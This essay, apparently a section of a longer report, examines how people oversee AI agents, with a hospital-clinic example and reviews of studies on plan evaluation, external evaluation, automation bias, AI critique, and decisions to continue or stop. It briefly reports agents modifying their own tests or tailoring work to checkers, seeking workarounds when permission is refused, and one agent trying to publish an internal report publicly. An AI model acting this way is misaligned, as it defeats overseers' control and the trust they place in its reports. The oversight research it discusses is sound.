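Finally, the agent proposes a measure of success, perhaps a 20 per cent fall in missed appointments within a month. She approves it because she has no figure of her own. When missed appointments fall by that much, she will truthfully report that the project met its target, and the record will show that she approved the target, even though the agent proposed it.

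### Do people notice what a plan assumes?

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people evaluate AI-generated plans. They gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft that followed it, both produced with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The researchers had planted flaws in three of the five plans: a wrong step in one, a missing step in another and irrelevant steps in the third.

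Before giving a final judgment, one group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third did both, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions was the most effective way to reduce over-reliance (accepting a flawed plan). Their figures support this only weakly. After correction for the number of comparisons, the assumptions group over-relied less than the what-if group, but no group differed significantly from the control group. In their statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had the lowest accuracy, at 33 per cent against 52 per cent for the control group.

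In the model, flawed plans also appear easier to judge than sound ones, but in the raw results they were harder. Both reversals would make sense if wrong answers had been coded as right ones in the model, but the paper presents the model's results as consistent with the raw figures. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the experiment gives an organisation no good reason to add a question about assumptions to its approval screen.

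The researchers also interviewed 12 other people as they worked. Five went to the draft first and only four began with the plan. When asked about assumptions, one participant noticed that the plan put one stakeholder's perspective ahead of another's, although the task description had not called for this. A reader checking for factual mistakes would probably have missed this flaw in the framing. But GPT-4o had written the list of assumptions participants could choose from, so those who did not type their own could question only assumptions the model had generated.

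### A research sprint

*We Ran a Research Sprint with AI. The AI Worked* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes a smaller study in which twelve AI researchers had to settle on a research question themselves and produce an empirical paper in 100 minutes. They worked in three teams of four, with Claude, ChatGPT and other AI tools. Their broad topic was how to track the development of a research idea when people and agents work together. A silent observer sat with each team and noted what happened to the AI output.

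The observers logged 33 interactions. The teams accepted one output unchanged and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision about the other 27. Sankaran and Banerjee also report that participants "silently delegated" the research question to Claude in the first ten minutes, and they list this as a problem that a better tool should address. This is a direct report of participants letting an AI system frame the problem without deciding to do so, but it is one line in a table of design proposals.

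The rest of the title says the research didn't work, but the study can't show that. Nobody scored the quality of the papers, and no team worked without AI for comparison. The 27 blanks may mean that people made their decisions privately or that the observers couldn't keep up. With such a deadline, the teams might have skipped the checking regardless of their tools, and two admitted to ploughing ahead. One team did take back a consequential part of the work after about half an hour by deciding to design its experiment without AI.

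### How well do AI systems choose problems?

Most experiments on this question concern research ideas, and few of them follow the ideas through to a result. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is an exception. It randomly assigned each of 43 language technology researchers an idea to carry out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written 24. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the results out of ten.

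| Average score | Before execution | After execution |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before execution, but their scores fell significantly more once people had tried them. They ended up below the human ideas, though with only 43 projects that final difference could be chance. Scores before execution mostly predicted later scores poorly, so a manager who picks the agent's most promising-sounding proposal is relying on poor evidence. The ideas all fell within seven topics that the researchers had chosen in advance, so the experiment compares ways of tackling a topic more than choices of what to work on.

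Newer studies suggest that AI agents match human researchers more closely on the broad problem than on the details. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared agents' ideas with the decisions behind published papers. For the best idea per paper, 42 per cent of the checklist items about the problem matched, compared with 16 per cent for the gap in existing research and 12 per cent each for the motivation and the method. *IdeaTaste* (2026) likewise finds that agents share many of a research community's directions but seldom arrive at its concrete approaches.

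Agreement with human authors is an imperfect measure of how well an agent chooses problems, because an agent that chose a better problem than they did would score badly. When *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) had eight models choose what to study next, they repeatedly preferred directions that the papers' authors had not recommended, and the study can't establish who was right. *IdeaTaste* provides a partial answer by finding that proposals departing from human research tended to be weaker, rather than simply being good ideas that people had overlooked.

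The low score for motivation matters most for framing. Two people can both say they are working on missed appointments, but if one is trying to save money and the other to treat patients, they will want different things from the agent.

AI systems are improving at problem framing. In *rTaste* (2026), models proposed cheap early experiments. Two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, produced most of the proposals judged to be non-obvious and to go beyond the paper they started from, although language models audited the results. *rTaste* also cites a 2026 risk assessment by the AI evaluation organisation METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI developers relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

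### Should people keep the framing?

The main argument for leaving framing to people is that an aim should reflect the values of those it affects. Patients live with the clinics' choice to prioritize either the waiting list or people who struggle to attend. Unlike Licklider's reason for having people set the goals, this argument doesn't weaken as machines improve. But it doesn't give the manager the right to decide alone. She may know little more than the agent does about what it's like to miss the only bus, so she would have to find out what patients value.

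However, AI systems may also improve a frame by exposing what it leaves out. Fischer suggests that a language model might have questioned the thinking behind the cockpit doors by drawing on incident reports, psychiatric research and earlier pilot suicides, which the expert committees of the time were poorly placed to consider. Citing Shin and colleagues, he accepts that the experimental evidence so far is discouraging.

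Shin and colleagues asked 280 people with design experience to reframe one of three problems with or without GPT-4o. Some chatted with it freely, some asked it for finished frames, and others followed a structured method with its help. Fifteen designers with a strong grasp of reframing rated the frames produced with GPT-4o no more novel or useful than the others. Among the people who used GPT-4o, those who scored well on a short quiz about reframing produced frames that were about 13 per cent more novel than the frames of those who scored badly. The researchers conclude that AI help widened the gap between experts and novices, but the evidence for this is weak because only 18 experts worked without it. The experiment also dates from August 2024, and current models may do better.

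*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that human reviewers did not rate research proposals significantly higher when they were written with AI assistance. Proposals written with AI addressed the same research question as those written by people working together in only one of 20 cases. Two groups of people might also have chosen different questions, so this doesn't show that the AI changed the question.

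*Human Tool* (2026) makes a stronger case for handing over control. In its experiment, an AI system organised the work and called on people when needed, and the researchers report better output for less effort. They argue that such a system can still serve human interests because people's judgments of usefulness and quality remain the standard. This defence leaves an important part of problem framing with people, who still set the criteria of success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in AI safety research, in which people choose or build the tests, AI systems search for methods that do well on them, and people refine the results.

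The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because finding a gap in a frame and deciding what to do about it are different tasks. An agent can point out that the manager's brief ignores patients who need an interpreter, and the manager can decide whether to include them. But she risks seeing only what the agent shows her, as a manager with only a veto does. She can reduce that risk by writing down the six parts herself and asking a few patients about them before she asks the agent what is missing.

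## External evaluation: judging results by independent evidence

When the clinics' agent reports that automated calls have cut missed appointments from 900 to 600, the manager checks the clinics' own record against the target of 9,300 patients in her brief. The clinics saw 9,150 patients, up from 9,100. Although 300 fewer patients missed an appointment, only 50 more came, and the other 250 cancelled too late for anyone else to have the slot. Even the increase of 50 may be due to chance, because the count would vary by a few dozen from month to month even if nothing had changed.

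Finding this out took her a few minutes. She could do it because she had chosen the measure herself and the agent had played no part in producing the clinics' record.

### Three kinds of independence

An evaluation is external to the extent that it is independent of the system that did the work. That independence can concern three things:

- **Criteria:** someone other than the agent decided what counts as success. The manager's figure of 9,300 qualifies. A target that the agent proposed and she accepted does not.
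- **Evidence:** the facts come from a source that the agent neither produced nor selected. Selection matters because an agent that passes on three messages from grateful patients has given her genuine evidence and may still have misled her.
- **Interest:** the person judging doesn't gain from a particular verdict. A supplier whose fee depends on attendance shouldn't be the one to count it, and neither should a manager whose bonus does.

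Developers often train AI models by rewarding answers that graders like, which can favour work that looks right over work that is right.

An evaluation may be only partly independent. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its staff's most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026. The staff set the tasks, but a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic sells Claude. The figure may well be right, but readers outside Anthropic have little to compare it with.

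### Approval, self-checks and tests

A person can approve an action without evaluating it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents. Of these, 63 per cent required approval or warnings before risky actions, but only 20 per cent reported logging or auditing what the agent did. At least four in ten therefore required approval or warnings without reporting any logging or auditing.

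An agent can also check its own work, which takes little effort and catches slips. But it uses the same interpretation of the request and usually the same data, so it will probably miss any misunderstanding it started with.

The same thing can happen with software tests, although a test looks more objective. A test runs a program on a known input and compares the result with an expected answer. Suppose the clinics' agent writes a program to count empty slots and takes "empty" to mean that the patient stayed away without cancelling. It then writes a test with ten bookings, in which two patients stay away without cancelling and one cancels an hour beforehand. The expected answer is two and the program returns two, so the test passes, but this shows only that the agent used the same definition in both. The manager would have counted the late cancellation as well, making three.

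Tests that somebody else wrote are better, but only if the agent can't alter them or tailor its work to them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) warns that coding agents may modify their own tests. Locking the tests prevents this, but *Building to the Test* (2026) concludes that when an agent can call its checker during development, a passing score doesn't mean it built what the user asked for. The usual remedy is to hold back some tests until the work is finished.

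Experienced developers know most of this but still take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it then did. One read the plan, raised any objections, and didn't care what the agent did between the plan and the result. Someone who read only the plan would not have known if the agent departed from it at any step.

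Many also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, because test results are easier to read than code. One developer thought that if people took full responsibility for the test cases, and those cases captured everything the designer wanted, nobody would need to look at the code. That position is coherent, but its condition is hard to meet, since a complete set of test cases amounts to a complete framing of the problem. At the other extreme, a developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues' decisions depended on knowing exactly how the code worked.

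Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as a necessary adaptation to having more material than anyone can read. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Factoring 8,633 by hand can mean trying two dozen prime numbers, but confirming that the answer is 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. A sudoku is also much easier to check than to solve. In these cases a person can delegate the search to a system she doesn't trust at all, because she can detect a wrong answer by checking it herself.

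Much professional work is harder to check. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI's account of running an internal model on ten research-level mathematics problems, notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A specialist has to follow a long argument to check each proof, since multiplication can't confirm the result.

Confirming that something is absent also takes a lot of work. Someone might have to check all 10,000 bookings to confirm that no patient wrongly lost an appointment, though a single such case would refute the claim. And some results take time to appear. If the manager wants to know whether evening clinics make patients healthier, she may have to wait a year, however well she designs the evaluation.

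Understanding what the agent has produced often takes most of the effort. One developer Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed wanted to change something as small as a font size, and spent quite a while working out the code an agent had written. Others found that they had to review everything again whenever an agent fixed a fault, because it might have changed other parts of the program.

Agents could make checking easier. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes that they provide material suited to the task, such as a note on how a data program treated missing values, or a view of the finished web page. For the clinics, this might be a list of every patient whose appointment the agent moved. The list would save the manager hours, but because the agent would have compiled it, she would still need to check part of it against the booking records.

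When agents produce work faster but people check it no faster than before, human review becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic connects the resulting bottleneck with Amdahl's law, the computing principle that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the speed of the whole.

Review time can sharply limit how much a team gains from writing faster. In a hypothetical case, a change to a program takes six days to write and four to review. If the team writes eight times faster, the writing takes three-quarters of a day and the whole change takes 4.75 days instead of ten, so the team works only about twice as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the team would be only two and a half times as fast as before. Any further gain would have to come from shortening the review, either by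 finding a better way to review or by looking less carefully.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* mentions a developer, from an earlier study of practitioners, whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. Someone reading 10,000 lines in a 40-hour week would have to read more than four lines a minute and do nothing else.

### What a second reviewer adds

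Organisations often respond by having an automated checker examine the work before a human reviewer does. The more the reviewer's mistakes overlap with the checker's, the less she adds.

If 50 of 1,000 items are faulty and the checker catches 90 per cent of the faults, it misses five. The person catches 80 per cent of faults when she works alone. We can expect her to catch four of those five only if they are no harder for her to spot than the other faults.

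| What the person does with the five faults the checker missed | She catches | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80 per cent, as she does in general | 4 | 1 |
| Catches 20 per cent | 1 | 4 |
| Defers to the checker | 0 | 5 |

Her general record doesn't reveal which row applies. A reviewer who finds 39 of the 45 faults that the checker also finds, and one of the five that it misses, has caught 40 out of 50, which is 80 per cent. She would look just as good in a test as a reviewer who finds four of the five. With these two catch rates, anything from none to all five of the missed faults could get past both of them. The number that matters is the share she catches of the faults that the checker missed, and an organisation can only learn it by looking at those faults separately. (The calculation leaves out sound items that either of them wrongly flags.)

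The person and the checker are likely to miss some of the same faults, because some faults are hard to see. They may also rely on the same records and have taken the purpose of the work from the same plan. If the clinics' agent and a checker both count a late cancellation as a success, and the manager reads only the booking system's figures, the three reviews provide little more evidence than one would.

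A second review is therefore useful only to the extent that it is independent of the first. The manager would learn more by calling twenty patients than by reading the agent's spreadsheet a third time. It also matters which items a reviewer checks. If the checker raises no false alarms, the 955 items it passed contain five faults, or one in 191. A reviewer who spends her day confirming the 45 items it flagged will feel productive but won't find any of those five.

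### Automation bias

The last row of the table is an extreme case of automation bias. Psychologists call it an error of commission when a person follows an automated aid's wrong advice, and an error of omission when she misses what the aid fails to flag.

In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions don't prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. That evidence predates AI agents by more than a decade, and much of it comes from tasks modelled on cockpits and control rooms, but an office worker who approves an agent's output between meetings also has competing tasks.

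More recent work suggests other ways a reviewer can lose her independence. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe approval fatigue, in which people who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying attention to what they are permitting. They also cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, and that they mistake a fluent style or the presence of citations for a sign of accuracy. Theirs is a position paper, but the point about order suggests a simple precaution. Before opening the agent's report, the manager can write down what she expects the clinics' record to show.

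The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed showed signs of the same bias, especially with unfamiliar material. One used an agent to write a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. The developer reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of Go. Another gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Such agreement can be good evidence, but two models that learned from much the same material may well make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

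Confidence is also a weak guide to whether work is correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers had difficulty telling correct AI-generated work from incorrect work but remained confident in their judgments. There is not yet a dependable estimate of how often people who supervise agents accept flawed work. Ghosh and colleagues tried to measure this in a 2026 experiment on flawed plans, but their raw and modelled results conflict.

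### Two papers their judges rejected

For research, where success has no simple measure, the best evaluator may be someone who has already worked on the same question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied this idea in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and can be controlled. The second was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that analyses tables. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of credit for using the model and more for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

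The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. A person had to fix only one technical fault, in the software that ran the agent. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap". The experiments had run properly and would have passed a check for that, but they didn't support the agent's conclusion.

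Ordinary peer review might have missed some of this. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. The committees were unreliable even though they were independent of the authors and of each other. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer can cheaply generate many papers, submit them all and announce only the ones that get in. The announced acceptances would be genuine but selectively reported.

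The original authors were experts with their own evidence, but their interests were less clearly independent. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and have released the expert reviews so that others can judge. Two papers are also a very small sample. A repeat of one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had a similar outcome, and the team plans further runs with newer models. For now, the study is good evidence that finished engineering is a poor guide to research quality, and weaker evidence about how good agents are at research in general.

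### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics ought to be the easiest case for external evaluation. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author can state a theorem and write out its proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The check depends only on the proof, not on whether a professor or an AI system wrote it. If Lean accepts a proof that has no gaps or extra assumptions, the theorem as stated in Lean is proved.

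On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. An unreleased model had produced them in an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

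OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a wrong sign in one manuscript invalidated its central argument and a construction that the other two used, and that OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts. Counting the three as separate successes would have meant counting one mistake three times. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but that some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones.

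A Lean proof removes that worry about validity, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Take the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the eighteenth century. If someone formalising it accidentally adds the condition that the number is also less than 2, the theorem becomes trivially true, because no such number exists, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. Lean can't detect the mistake, so a person has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. These are usually far shorter than the proof, so reading them instead saves work, but the reader has to know the field.

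A formal proof can also differ from the paper that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a faulty argument that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model returned a proof that used the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only the acceptance might have believed the original argument was sound.

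They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper uses four additional derivatives of a function to bound a quantity, while the closest Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The theorem therefore probably holds, but a mathematician who uses the stronger estimate from the paper would be relying on a step that the Lean proof doesn't cover.

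Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating ordinary mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. Their result, which concerns all possible texts, rules out a perfect automatic translator but doesn't prevent a specialist from confirming that a particular theorem says what it should.

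Human attention is again the scarce resource. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 of the October manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant, and only one with a Lean proof. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. A valid proof that nobody can follow still shows that the theorem is true, but it doesn't do much of what mathematicians want proofs to do, such as suggest how to solve the next problem.

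OpenAI's practice has varied. A model generated the arguments in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, but OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts, formalised the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. Staff could hardly have done the same for 722 manuscripts at once. In late October the company announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the committee releases the proof, outside mathematicians have no independent evidence for judging the claim.

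### Using AI systems to evaluate

If people can't read everything, AI systems can do some of the evaluating. Three methods try to keep the final judgment with a person:

- **Critique:** an AI system looks for faults in the work, and a person checks each one it reports. A critic might tell the clinics' manager that 250 patients cancelled within an hour of their appointments. Confirming this in the records is much easier than thinking to look for it.
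- **Debate:** two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions and a person decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so that a judge who couldn't have found the flaw can recognise it once an opponent points to it.
- **Decomposition:** an AI system divides a large question into smaller ones that a person can answer. "Did the calls work?" becomes how many patients came, how many would have come anyway, and whether any group did worse.

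Each method has a characteristic weakness. When a critic reports no problems, the work may be sound or the critic may have missed its flaws. Two debaters may share a false assumption that neither has any reason to attack, or the more persuasive one may win with the weaker case. A set of small questions can leave out the important one, so that correct answers to all of them still lead to a wrong conclusion.

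The most useful recent measurement of critique comes from Anthropic, which now has Claude read every proposed change to its code. The company went back over bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai and found that this automated review would have caught about a third of them before release. Those bugs had all got past the checks in use at the time, so this is close to the figure needed for the two-reviewer calculation, which is the share of faults missed by the other reviewers that a new reviewer catches. If the same rate applied to the five faults in that example, the new reviewer would catch one or two.

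That is a real gain, with some reservations. Anthropic tested its own product retrospectively and doesn't report the number of false alarms, which also take up engineers' time. It also says its engineers wrote the code being reviewed, whereas Claude now writes most of the company's code. A Claude reviewer might miss more errors in code written by another Claude if the two tend to make the same mistakes, and this test can't rule that out.

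The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, and the agent that reviewed its own drafts never recommended accepting one. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The reviews also listed the most damaging faults among many small ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight.

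Using an assistant to critique an agent's work may only move the problem, because a manager who can't judge the agent may not be able to judge the assistant either. Adding a second critic to check the first doesn't solve this. If the assistant reports no faults, the manager has to take its word for it or test it on errors she already knows about. But if it points to something she can check, she doesn't need to trust it. Even a critic that is wrong most of the time could be worth having if each claim takes only a minute to confirm.

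The chain of assistants also has to end in evidence that no AI system supplied. For the clinics that can be a count of patients, but other work may have no check so simple. When the mathematician who wrote for Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile October results, the reply was that it was "a serious hallucination" and that nobody should cite it without a complete expert audit. The proof had come from another OpenAI model. A reader who couldn't follow the mathematics would know only that at least one of the two models was wrong, and would still need an expert to check the proof.

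## Meta-level control: deciding when to continue, change course or stop

The clinics' manager now has a result she can trust. After a month of automated calls, the clinics saw 9,150 patients, 150 short of her target. She could run the calls for another month, try something else or give up, but she can't decide from the attendance count alone. Each choice costs money and takes some of her time.

### Acting, reasoning, and reasoning about reasoning

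Computer scientists faced this kind of decision when building programs that had to plan under time pressure. Cox and Raja (2011) distinguish three levels in *Metareasoning*. The ground level is what happens in the world, such as a telephone ringing in a patient's kitchen. The object level is the reasoning that selects actions, such as working out whom to ring and when. The meta-level is reasoning about that reasoning, including how much of it to do, such as deciding whether to spend another day analysing the call records.

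The simplest case is a program that always has a usable plan and can improve it by working longer. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published the classic account of how such a program should choose between planning further and acting. As Cox and Raja summarise it, the program should keep planning only while the expected improvement outweighs the harm from the delay. More analysis is therefore worthless if no possible result would change the decision. If the manager will end the calls whatever the agent discovers, she shouldn't ask for another report on them.

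These programs regulated their own reasoning, whereas the manager has to regulate an agent's work from outside. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, presented a psychological model of how students manage their own learning through two flows of information, and the manager needs both. Monitoring informs the meta-level about the work below, and control sends back instructions to start, continue or end an activity. The manager with only a stop button had control but couldn't monitor the work, and receiving every log would not have been enough either if she couldn't change the agent's instructions.

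In their model, the meta-level represents the object level but not the other way round. An AI agent may not fit this model. It can read the manager's instructions and past decisions, so its reports may come to suit what she tends to approve.

### The available decisions

An approval screen usually offers a yes and a no, but the manager has more choices than that.

| Decision | What it could mean at the clinics | What would favour it |
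|---|---|---|
| Continue | Run the calls for another month | Attendance is still rising |
| Switch method | Arrange transport instead | The calls reach patients who still can't come |
| Add resources | Pay for calls in more languages | The calls work for patients who understand them |
| Seek help | Ask the receptionists why patients cancel | Nobody can explain the 250 late cancellations |
| Widen or narrow the agent's freedom | Let it change call times unasked, or approve each change | Its earlier changes were sound and easy to reverse, or they weren't |
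| Reopen the frame | Ask whether these patients need to come to a hospital at all | Several methods have failed for the same reason |
| Stop | End the project | No remaining option is worth its cost |

Reopening the frame can mean changing the goal, the criteria for success or any other part of it. It is also an easy way to hide a failure. If the manager lowers her target from 9,300 patients to 9,100 after seeing the result, the calls would count as a success even though no more patients were treated. She should write down why she changed the target, and judge the calls by the original one.

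Restricting what an agent does can be unexpectedly difficult. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that agents look for another route when a person refuses permission. Participants also saw agents do more than they were asked without breaking any permission rule. Anthropic describes a case in its own offices where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt. A refusal therefore works better if it also rules out other ways of doing the same thing.

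How much freedom an agent gets may depend more on the supervisor than on the work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the autonomy that developers reported giving their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. Some of that variation may reflect differences in the developers' skill or projects, but the pattern would worry an organisation that wanted the riskiest work to get the closest supervision.

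### When another hour is worth its cost

Suppose the manager asks the agent to find out why 250 patients cancelled late. Finding a cause she could act on would be worth £300 to the clinics. Each hour of work costs £55, including the time she spends reviewing it. The agent has a 30 per cent chance of finding the cause in the next hour. If it fails, the chance falls to 15 per cent in the second hour and, if it fails again, to 5 per cent in the third.

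| Hour | Chance of success | Expected gain | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | £90 | £55 | Continue |
| Second | 15% | £45 | £55 | Stop |
| Third | 5% | £15 | £55 | Stop |

She should pay for one hour and then stop if it fails. An hour is worth buying only if its chance of success is above about 18 per cent (£55 divided by £300). The £55 spent on the first hour shouldn't affect whether she buys a second, because she can't get it back either way.

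If she authorises one hour, her expected profit is £35. If she lets the agent work for up to three hours, stopping early only if it succeeds, her expected profit is about £4. The opportunity to reconsider after an hour is therefore worth about £31 to her, provided she uses it.

When the chance of success rises over time, looking only one hour ahead can lead her to stop too early. Suppose the agent needs an hour to put the records in order, with a 5 per cent chance of finding the cause as it does so. If it doesn't, it has a 60 per cent chance in the second hour. The first hour alone would lose money on average, but the two-hour plan costs about £107 on average and brings an expected £186, so she should authorise both. Anyone running a failing project can claim that the next stage will pay off, so she should decide beforehand what the first hour has to produce.

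The calculation also includes no cost of failure beyond that of the hour itself. If the agent could contact patients while it worked, and each hour carried a 10 per cent risk of a mistake costing £400, the expected cost of an hour would be £95, and even the first hour wouldn't be worth it.

### Who estimates the chances?

The expected gain is easy to calculate once the manager has the chances of success, but these usually come from the agent's own progress reports. If a report leads her to put the second hour's chance at 25 per cent instead of 15, the expected gain rises from £45 to £75 and she pays for an hour she should have refused. Even a true remark that only one problem remains could be enough to mislead her in this way.

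People also misjudge their own progress. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which college students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would remember every one. They later recalled 49 per cent. Each student had only one chance to study each item, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of work, but it shows that feeling finished can be a poor reason to stop.

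Nelson and Narens treat what people say about their own minds as readings from an imperfect instrument whose errors researchers can study. The manager can treat the agent's progress reports the same way by recording what it predicted and what happened. Suppose 20 earlier tasks were unfinished after an hour, and three of them succeeded in the next hour. She can then estimate that a similar task has roughly a 15 per cent chance of succeeding if she gives it another hour. Twenty tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but she can still compare it with the agent's optimistic predictions.

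People can also stop too soon. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, 19 per cent of the sessions in which an apparent novice ran into trouble ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Some of these novices probably gave up when a better instruction would have rescued the work. Others may have been right to stop, because someone who can't steer the agent out of trouble is less likely to succeed by spending another hour on it. The transcripts don't show what would have happened if these people had continued.

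### How many agents can one person supervise?

A manager with several agents also has to divide her attention. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich studied a similar problem in the early 2000s, when they asked how many robots one person could operate. They called this number fan-out. If each agent can work unattended for *N* minutes and then needs *A* minutes of attention, the limit is

*N*/*A* + 1.

If each agent can work unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. While the first agent works, she attends to the other four in turn, and then the first needs her again. If each agent needs 10 minutes of attention, the limit falls to three.

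These are upper limits. A person can manage five agents only if she is busy every minute of the day and the agents need her at evenly spaced times. If she takes two minutes to remember what each agent was doing, the attention required rises from five minutes to seven, and she can manage only three. Agents that run for longer don't necessarily raise the limit. If each agent works for 40 minutes but then needs 10 minutes of review, the original limit of five doesn't change.

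The formula also does not account for the quality of her attention. If she glances at each agent for a minute, she can apparently supervise 21 of them. An organisation that counts agents per supervisor will reward her for these brief checks unless it also counts the mistakes she misses.

### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed study so far of how people make these choices. It draws on Claude Code sessions and on customers' use of Claude through their own software.

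- **Approval:** people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving any individual action in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.
- **Interruptions:** people with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent.
- **Requests for clarification:** on the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The commonest reason, at 35 per cent of these stops, was to offer a choice between approaches.
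- **Interventions:** among Anthropic's own staff, the average number per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, according to a Claude model that judged the sessions.

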